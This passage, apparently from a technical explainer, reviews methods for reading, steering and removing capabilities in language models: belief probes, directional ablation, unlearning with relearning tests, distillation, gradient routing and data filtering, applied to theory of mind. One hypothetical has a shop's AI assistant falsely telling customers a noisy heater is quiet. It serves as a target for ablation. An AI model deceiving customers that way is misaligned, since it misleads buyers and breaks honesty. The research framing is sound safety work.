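where h_o is the activation from the original story, h_c is the one from the other story, I leaves a vector unchanged, and P keeps only the part of a vector that lies in the subspace. Leaving out the first term gives (I − P) h_o = h_o − P h_o, which is the ablation of that subspace. One could ablate the subspace for the answer's ordering ID and ask about Bob's belief, the actual contents of the bottle, and which drink the story mentions first. If the model could no longer answer any of these, the subspace would be shared.

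The part that tracks who can see what is a better candidate for selective removal. Without it, a model might still represent that Bob put beer in the bottle but fail to infer that he also knows about Carla's coffee. This would remove one inference about knowledge rather than theory of mind as a whole. The removal might also affect other relations between people, such as who told whom.

### Reading beliefs from activations

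Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024) had earlier shown in *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* that a simple classifier can detect a character's belief in a model's activations. In one of their stories, Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a co-worker replaces it with almond milk. Noor sees the swap in one version but not in the other. The researchers followed each version with a statement, such as that the pitcher contains almond milk, and recorded the output of every attention head in Mistral-7B-Instruct at the last token. They then trained linear classifiers on these outputs to detect whether the statement was true and whether Noor would believe it.

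The best head for reality gave 97.8% accuracy and the best one for Noor's view gave 78.3%, where guessing would give 50% for each. For her view, most heads did no better than guessing. A classifier that detected only whether the statement was true would be right about Noor when she saw the switch and wrong when she did not, so it would also score 50%. The better heads must therefore contain information about what she saw as well as about the milk. The best head could also distinguish all four combinations of what is true and what Noor thinks with 79.0% accuracy, where guessing would give 25%.

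This shows that the information is present but not that the model uses it. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) describes the results of such classifiers as an upper bound on the information a model could be using. Prakash and colleagues cite a proposal that an internal state should count as a belief representation only if it meets several criteria, including that the model uses it.

In *CoSToM*, Li, Shi and Deng (2026) tried to read mental states from a model's activations by having the model interpret them. One copy of the model read a conversation in which two people negotiated over food, water and firewood. The researchers inserted its activations from one layer into a second copy, which then answered questions about what each person believed, wanted or intended. Accuracy was highest with activations from early layers. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, accuracy on the first person's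 desires was 40.8% at layer 2, 22.4% at layer 10 and 2.4% at layer 24.

Li and colleagues conclude that models encode theory of mind mostly in their early layers. But activations at an early layer are still close to the text, so the second copy could read the conversation from them and work out the answer on its own. Even at layer 0, accuracy was 37.4%. The low accuracy at later layers may only mean that the second copy can't interpret those activations. The other two studies point to the middle layers. Zhu and colleagues' best heads for Noor's view were all in layer 10 of 32, and the markers in Prakash and colleagues' stories moved to the drinks and the last token roughly in the middle of the model.

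Li and colleagues also give an example of a model identifying what its negotiating partner wanted without using that information. When asked directly, the model correctly said that the partner wanted firewood, but when told to continue the negotiation, it offered water. Removing whatever allowed it to answer the direct question might not change how it negotiates.

### Steering beliefs

Zhu and colleagues also tested whether the directions they had found affect a model's answers. They added directions to the outputs of selected heads while the model answered questions about new stories. One direction, taken from the classifier for all four combinations, pointed towards "true for the character but false in reality". The next table shows the percentage of stories each model answered correctly in the true-belief version, the false-belief version, and both.

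| Model and direction | True belief | False belief | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, none | 95 | 33 | 31 |
| Mistral-7B, random | 97 | 33 | 32 |
| Mistral-7B, character's view only | 96 | 30 | 29 |
| Mistral-7B, true for the character, false in reality | 85 | 66 | 58 |
| DeepSeek-7B, none | 73 | 47 | 37 |
| DeepSeek-7B, true for the character, false in reality | 63 | 74 | 38 |

In Mistral, steering with the combined direction nearly doubled the share of stories that the model got right in both versions. When Zhu and colleagues used the same direction on other tasks, false-belief accuracy rose from 30% to 40% on questions about what a character would do, and from 63.8% to 71.0% on the ToMi stories. The model's MMLU score barely changed (57.5% to 57.7%).

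In DeepSeek, the same method raised false-belief accuracy by 27 points, but the share of stories where the model got both versions right rose by only one point. Steering seems to have made the model give the false-belief answer more often without making it much better at identifying when that answer was right. False-belief scores alone would have made this look like a large improvement in theory of mind.

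Steering Mistral along the direction for the character's view alone had almost no effect, although the classifier could detect that view well above chance. A belief may therefore not be steerable even in the place where a classifier can detect it.

Li and colleagues also call their method "steering", but it involves further training. They freeze the second copy of the model and train small sets of added parameters in the early layers of the first copy until the second copy answers questions about mental states correctly. They report that this improves negotiation and persuasion. The result shows that training early layers can improve a model's use of theory of mind, but the method doesn't produce a direction that a developer could ablate.

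### Why steering does not show that removal will work

A developer might read and steer a belief at one head but fail to remove it there, because other heads carry it too. Suppose two heads each output +1 if Noor would agree with a statement and −1 if she would not, and a later layer adds them and answers "yes" if the sum is positive. When she would disagree, the sum is −2 and the answer is "no". A classifier can read her view perfectly from the first head alone. Adding 3 to that head's output changes the sum to 1 and the answer to "yes", so steering works too. But setting the first head's output to zero leaves a sum of −1 and the answer is still "no", so the developer has to find both heads to remove the information.

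Information may also remain in a form the original classifier could not detect. When Zhu and colleagues used a small neural network instead of a linear classifier, accuracy generally rose, so the heads contain some information about beliefs that no single direction captures.

Ablation might also remove an answer but leave the model able to work it out, as with Steele and colleagues' belief router. Zhu and colleagues' direction relates to whether a particular statement is true for a character. Without that direction, the model might be unable to judge the statement but still use what Noor saw to predict what she will pour into the next cappuccino.

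Even if an ablation completely removes theory of mind on one set of stories, it may not do so on another. Prakash and colleagues repeated some of their experiments on BigToM, the more varied set of stories that Zhu and colleagues had used. They found signs of the same lookbacks in similar layers, but the subspaces that held the ordering IDs were significantly different. Ablating the subspace from Bob and Carla's story could therefore leave much of the information in Noor's story in place. Zhu and colleagues' direction partly carried over from BigToM to ToMi, but a poorly matched direction harms steering much less than it harms ablation, as explained earlier.

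## What to use when one direction is not enough

If ablating one direction fails, a developer can try several other methods. Some change what the model does while it runs but leave its abilities in place. Others change how the model is trained, and can remove an ability or keep it from forming. These need much more data and computing power, and two of them require training the model from scratch.

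### Narrowing the target

A developer may object to one use of an ability rather than to the ability itself. *A Survey of Theory of Mind in Large Language Models* (Nguyen, 2025) lists several ways better theory of mind could make a model more dangerous to its users. The model could infer private details from how they write, deceive them more skilfully, or encourage them to trust it and become attached to it as they would to a person.

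Each of these risks involves behaviour that is easier to target than theory of mind. For attachment, the target could be the model's claims to have a mind, which a developer can change while leaving theory of mind mostly intact, as described earlier. For privacy, it could be the model's representation of the user. Nguyen cites a study in which linear classifiers predicted a writer's characteristics from a model's activations with an average accuracy of 80% on real conversations. A direction for the user's level of education, for example, is therefore a reasonable candidate for ablation, though removing it might also stop the model from adjusting its explanations to the user.

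Suppose a shop's AI assistant tells customers that a heater is quiet, although its product sheet lists the heater as noisy. This deception has a clear marker because anyone can compare the answer with the sheet. The contrast set would pair honest and dishonest answers about the same products. After the ablation, the developer should also ask the model what a customer who has read only the advertisement believes about the heater. If the model still answers correctly, the ablation has removed one misuse of theory of mind but not the ability itself.

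The ability can still be misused in other ways, so this approach suits a developer who wants to correct a model's habits but offers little protection against someone who wants to use the model for fraud.

### Removing part of a component

If full ablation does too much damage, the developer can remove only a fraction α of the component:

x' = x − αr(r·x)

With α = 0 nothing changes, and α = 1 is ordinary ablation. In the earlier example, where x = (2, 1, 2) and r = (0.6, 0.8, 0), α = 0.5 gives (1.4, 0.2, 2), and the component along r falls from 2 to 1.

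Repeating a partial cut at every layer removes much more than the fraction α. If α is 0.1 and a 32-layer model applies the cut twice per layer, a component present from the start shrinks to 0.9⁶⁴, or about 0.1% of its size, while anything the last layer adds loses only a tenth. Editing the weights avoids this, because replacing W with W − αr(rᵀW) shrinks each contribution only once, when the model adds it to the stream. The two methods are equivalent for full ablation but not for partial ablation, where developers usually want the weight edit.

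Partial removal also spares the strongest cases. Suppose the behaviour appears whenever the component exceeds 3. Halving a component of 5 leaves 2.5 and stops the behaviour, but halving a component of 8 leaves 4 and doesn't. A cap avoids this by removing only the part above some limit c:

x' = x − r · max(0, r·x − c)

With c = 3, components of 5 and 8 both become 3, and a component of 2 doesn't change. The cap is a simple form of input-dependent steering because it changes only activations whose component exceeds c.

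Abdullaev and colleagues' method, described earlier, is a more elaborate form because the shift depends on which cluster an activation is near. In the example with clusters at (3, 0) and (0, 3), it would move an activation at (2.5, 0.5) to near (−0.5, 0.5). Subtracting the average shift of (1.5, 1.5) would move it to (1, −1), which is twice as far from (0, 0), where the examples without the behaviour are.

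Abdullaev and colleagues report that their method reduced toxicity in tests on toxic text without raising perplexity or lowering scores on other tasks. But a method of this kind shifts every activation it receives. An activation at (0, 0) is equally far from both clusters, so it would move to (−1.5, −1.5). The developer may therefore need a detector that applies the shift only when the behaviour is likely. Dividing the examples into groups also makes each estimate noisier. In the earlier table, 200 examples per class gave a cosine of 0.84 with the true direction, but five groups of 40 per class would each give about 0.57.

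### Removing several directions or features

When a behaviour takes several forms, the developer can ablate a subspace of several directions, as described earlier, though the text may become less coherent. The first direction from a contrast set usually captures what the examples have in common. Later ones capture how the examples differ, such as in topic or phrasing, and the model needs this information for nearly everything it writes. The number of directions alone doesn't explain the loss of coherence, since five random directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions hold only about 0.1% of a typical activation's squared length. It makes sense to stop adding directions when the next one would reduce coherence more than it improves control.

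Sparse autoencoders, the networks used earlier to find language features, allow a more selective edit. An autoencoder approximates an activation as a constant plus a sum of features,

x ≈ b + a₁f₁ + a₂f₂ + …

where each f is a feature's direction and each a is its strength, which is zero for most features on any given token. To remove features 1 and 2, the developer subtracts a₁f₁ + a₂f₂ and leaves the rest of x alone. If neither feature is active, nothing changes. Directional ablation, by contrast, removes any component along f₁, including one that comes from an overlapping feature with a different meaning.

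This works best when a few features cover the target. Ablating two features per layer was enough to impair most single languages, as described earlier, but not English. A broad subject can involve hundreds of features. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) searched an autoencoder's roughly 16,000 features for medical ones and kept 600, ranging from one for general health information to one for a single drug. They used the features to label text and did not edit them. Some also responded to biochemistry, so they counted a word as medical only if it strongly activated at least two of the 600, or if it activated one and was next to a medical word. Removing all 600 features would probably damage some of the model's knowledge of chemistry too.

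### Ablating a direction during training

Fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of examples, can teach a model something the developer didn't intend. Suppose a company fine-tunes an assistant on transcripts of its best salespeople, who flatter their customers. The assistant will learn to flatter as well as learn about the products. Concept ablation fine-tuning, a method from 2025, ablates the unwanted direction throughout fine-tuning and switches the ablation off afterwards.

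It works because training adjusts weights according to the gradient, which records how the loss would change with each activation. If g is the gradient at the ablated activation x', the gradient at the original activation x is

g − r(r·g)

This applies the same projection as before to the gradient, removing its component along r. Plain gradient descent therefore doesn't train any part of the model to write more flattery along r, and the assistant has to reduce its loss in other ways, such as by learning the products. The protection is imperfect, because common training algorithms rescale each entry of the gradient separately, which can reintroduce a component along r. The model may also learn to flatter along another direction.

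Other researchers tried the opposite in 2025 and got similar results. They added the unwanted direction during training, which already produced the behaviour, so training put little pressure on the model to learn it. Both methods require the developer to identify the direction in advance. Neither removes what the model could do before the fine-tuning. To check the result, the developer should count flattering answers with the intervention switched off, since customers will use the model that way.

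### Unlearning and the relearning test

To remove a capability from an existing model, developers usually try unlearning. They fine-tune the model to do badly on a forget set, which contains examples of the unwanted capability, and to do as well as before on a retain set. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, compared three ways of doing this. Gradient difference minimises

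loss on the retain set − loss on the forget set

so the model gets steadily worse at the forget set. Maximum entropy trains the model to consider every next token equally likely on the forget set. Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) pushes the activations on the forget set towards a random vector and keeps those on the retain set close to their original values.

In one experiment, the goal was to remove multiplication and division from a small model but keep addition and subtraction. Maximum entropy left the model with 1.3% accuracy on multiplication and division and 80% on addition and subtraction. RMU left it with 6.8% and 62%, so it removed less of what it was meant to remove and did more damage to the rest. These methods need access to the weights and only a small amount of labelled text, in this case less than 0.01% of what the model was trained on.

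The relearning test checks whether the ability is gone. A developer fine-tunes the model briefly on data related to the ability and measures how quickly it returns. Any model can learn Korean from enough Korean text, so the developer also needs to run the same test on a model that never had the ability. If the unlearned model improves much faster than that model, most of the ability was still there.

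Lee and colleagues showed why this test is necessary. They trained one model with 100 million parameters on English and Korean and another on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to match the English-only model's output probabilities on text in both languages, until their outputs hardly differed. But when they fine-tuned both models on Korean, the formerly bilingual one learned it much faster.

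The speed of relearning depends on the fine-tuning settings, so Lee and colleagues tried several learning rates and reported the fastest recovery. Even fine-tuning on unrelated text can bring an ability back. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports that a method that scrambles a model's activations on hazardous biology quickly stopped working when the model was fine-tuned on ordinary Wikipedia articles. A developer should therefore run the test with both related and unrelated text.

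Directional ablation in the weights would probably do badly on this test. It removes only one direction from each matrix and leaves intact the other parts of the model that produce the behaviour, so training has little to restore.

### Distilling the unlearned model

Distillation trains a student model to reproduce the output probabilities of a teacher model. When Lee and colleagues distilled an unlearned model into a student with random starting weights, the student learned the wanted abilities. When retrained on the unwanted ones, it learned them much more slowly than the teacher did, in some cases taking nearly as long as a model that had never seen the relevant data. The teacher's weights still held traces of the unwanted abilities, but the student was trained only on the teacher's outputs, which no longer showed them.

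Training a student from random weights takes a lot of compute, so Lee and colleagues also tried starting from a damaged copy of the unlearned model. They shrank the copy's weights, added random noise, and distilled until it recovered at least 95% of the teacher's performance on the retain set or completed one pass through the training data. More damage slowed relearning but took longer to repair. At the strongest damage setting, the model resisted relearning about as well as one trained on perfectly filtered data, using 60–80% as much compute.

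The side effects were larger in a realistic model. After the researchers removed hazardous knowledge from Gemma-2-2B, a Google model with two billion parameters, its MMLU score fell by 4.88% on average. They attribute this to distilling on too little text, equivalent to 0.015% of the model's original training data. A company with its own training data and more computing power might see a smaller drop, but the researchers did not test this.

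### Storing a capability where it can be removed

With gradient routing, the developer prepares for removal during the model's initial training. They reserve some parameters for the unwanted capability, train the model so that the capability is concentrated in them, and then set them to zero. This resembles a unit lesion, except that the developer decides in advance what the units will do.

*Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) uses a version that treats three kinds of text differently. Text labelled as unwanted passes through the whole model but updates only the reserved parameters. Text labelled as wanted passes through the model with the reserved parameters set to zero, so the rest of the model learns to work without them. Unlabelled text trains the model as usual.

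They tested this on a model with 254 million parameters trained on English Wikipedia. In each layer, they reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 MLP units for biology, which made up 3.7% of the text. After they zeroed these, the model predicted biology articles worse than models trained with every article labelled as biology filtered out. It had also learned less biology from articles on medicine and chemistry, which the filter had left in. On general topics, it was about as good as an ordinary model trained with 5% less compute.

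The next table shows how much biology text it took to bring each model back to the level of a model with nothing removed.

| Method | Fine-tuning steps | Biology tokens |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | 50 | 13 million |
| Filtering out biology | 325 | 85 million |
| Filtering out biology and related subjects | 350 | 92 million |
| Gradient routing | 350 | 92 million |

The full training text contained about 137 million biology tokens. The model with gradient routing needed about two thirds of that amount, while the model unlearned with RMU needed about a tenth.

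Gradient routing also works when some labels are missing. In a separate experiment, Shilov and colleagues trained a bilingual model with a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, left unlabelled, and then removed its Spanish. Afterwards, the model knew about as much Spanish as an ordinary model would learn from 965,000 tokens, less than 1% of the unlabelled amount. Once the reserved parameters begin to handle Spanish, unlabelled Spanish text mostly updates them too.

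These models are tiny by current standards, and the researchers measured only how well the models predicted text, not what tasks they could do. The method also requires control over the original training. One advantage is that a single training run produces two models, one with the capability for trusted users and one without it for everyone else.

### Filtering the training data

The most direct way to keep a capability out of a model is to leave the relevant text out of its training data. Rathi and Radford filtered medicine out of the training data for models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, but tried to keep biology. They compared dropping whole documents with dropping single tokens that a small classifier labelled as medical. In the strictest version, they replaced each medical token with a placeholder, so the models never saw it.

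Token filtering worked better than document filtering, and its advantage grew with model size. The largest token-filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computing power, compared with about 1/30 for document filtering. The token-filtered model scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions. It did slightly worse in biology and not noticeably worse in other subjects. In the relearning test, it needed 13 times as much medical text to catch up as a model of the same size that had unlearned medicine with RMU.

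A linear classifier could pick out medical tokens from the filtered models' activations almost as well as from an unfiltered model's, though it was worse at telling neurology from infectious disease. A direction that detects a subject is therefore poor evidence that the model is competent in that subject.

O'Brien and colleagues tested filtering on a larger scale, with models of 6.9 billion parameters trained on 550 billion tokens. Their strictest filter removed the 8.4% of documents in the main training phase that contained at least two terms linked to hazardous biology. The filtered models resisted 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of text about hazardous biology, more than ten times as much as models protected by later fine-tuning could withstand. The researchers saw no loss in unrelated abilities.

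Filtered models can still use hazardous information supplied in the prompt, a weakness that relearning tests miss. They answered questions about hazardous biology well when the prompt included a passage with the answer. Anyone who relies on filtering should therefore also test the model with the missing information in the prompt.

### Whether any of this would work on theory of mind

Nobody appears to have published an attempt to unlearn theory of mind or to filter it out of a model's training data. Nguyen lists unlearning and steering among the ways to reduce the risks while keeping the useful parts, but reports no experiment. We can therefore only infer whether the results above carry over to theory of mind.

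Belief reasoning is hard to filter out of training data mainly because it is spread through novels, news reports, emails and arguments, alongside everything else those texts teach. The amount of text involved is a smaller obstacle. Half of the training data in Lee and colleagues' language experiment was Korean, and they still removed it, but Korean comes in separate documents that are easy to label. Token filtering doesn't solve the problem. A classifier can label "catheter" as medical, but in "Sally looked in the basket", the word that depends on Sally's belief is "basket". Dropping "thinks" and "believes" would still leave many examples of people acting on what they believe.

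O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge that comes from a small share of documents, but not for broad tendencies such as toxicity. Theory of mind is a capability, like the biology knowledge for which filtering worked, but it isn't a set of facts and probably doesn't come from a small share of documents.

The way models acquire theory of mind supports the same conclusion. *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models* (Rivière, Jones and Trott, 2026) tested two families of models at many points during training on 192 short passages about moved objects. The Pythia models, trained on about a tenth as much text as the OLMo 2 models, stayed at chance at every size. The smallest OLMo 2 model also stayed at chance, despite training on more text. Only the OLMo 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters improved, fairly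 late in training. The ability to report plain facts about a scene, such as who moved the shovel, generally came first.

If false-belief reasoning builds on the ability to follow a situation, a developer can't prevent it by filtering out that ability without ruining the model. This fits the finding that lesions aimed at theory of mind also harmed the tracking of objects in boxes. But the order in which two abilities appear does not prove that one depends on the other. The larger models' grasp of beliefs was also fragile, because they gave more false-belief answers when the question contained "thinks", even about characters who had seen the move.

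Gradient routing would have trouble for a related reason. *Gradient Routing* (2024), which introduced the method, advises developers to consider how much of the training data they are routing and whether the part of the model reserved for that data has enough capacity to learn it. If a large share of ordinary text depends on beliefs, the reserved part would have to be large, and removing it would also remove much else.

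Distillation passes on whatever the teacher still does. A teacher that has unlearned only false-belief stories may still track what people know and want when it predicts dialogue, and a student could learn theory of mind from those predictions. Arithmetic is the most encouraging precedent because multiplication, like theory of mind, is a skill rather than a list of facts. But sentences that require theory of mind are much harder to separate from other sentences than multiplication problems are from addition problems.

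Concept ablation fine-tuning can't prevent theory of mind, because the model already has it before fine-tuning begins, but it might limit later gains. In OLMo 2 13B, post-training markedly improved answers about where a character with a false belief would look, so a developer could test whether ablating a direction during post-training prevents that improvement.

A first filtering experiment would be to train a model on data without the standard false-belief formats, as *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models* suggests. The test stories in that study were already absent from OLMo 2's training data, and the model still rose above chance after seeing 12.5% of that data. If a model also rose above chance without seeing any stories of the same type, the ability would have to come from more ordinary text, and filtering would be unlikely to remove it.

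The experiment would be expensive because it would probably need larger models than those in the studies above. Those models, with 254 million and 1.8 billion parameters, would probably fail false-belief stories with or without filtering. A filtered model's failure can be attributed to filtering only if an unfiltered model of the same size, trained on the same amount of text, passes.

### Matching the method to the need

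| Need | Method | Main cost | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop one misuse of an ability | Ablate a direction for that misuse | Other misuses remain possible | The misuse stops, and direct questions about the ability still get right answers |
| Weaken a behaviour | Partial removal in the weights, or a cap | Partial removal may spare the strongest cases | Measure the behaviour at several strengths |
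| Control a behaviour with several forms | Input-dependent steering, feature edits or subspace ablation | More examples, and less coherent text as directions are added | Score each form separately, with a control of equal size |
| Keep fine-tuning from teaching a behaviour | Concept ablation fine-tuning | A direction must be known in advance | Test with the ablation switched off |
| Suppress a capability cheaply | Unlearning by fine-tuning | Further training soon restores it | Relearning test |
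| Remove a capability from an existing model for good | Unlearning, then distillation | Most of the cost of retraining, and some general ability | Relearning test against a model that never learned it |
| Build a new model without a capability, with incomplete labels | Gradient routing | Training from scratch, with about 5% more computing | The same test, plus general text prediction |
| Build a new model without some narrow knowledge | Data filtering | Training from scratch, and a little knowledge of nearby subjects | The same test, plus questions with the facts supplied |
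| Remove theory of mind as a whole | No demonstrated method | Probably much of the model's grasp of stories and conversation | False and true beliefs, photograph stories, object tracking and conversation, before and after relearning |
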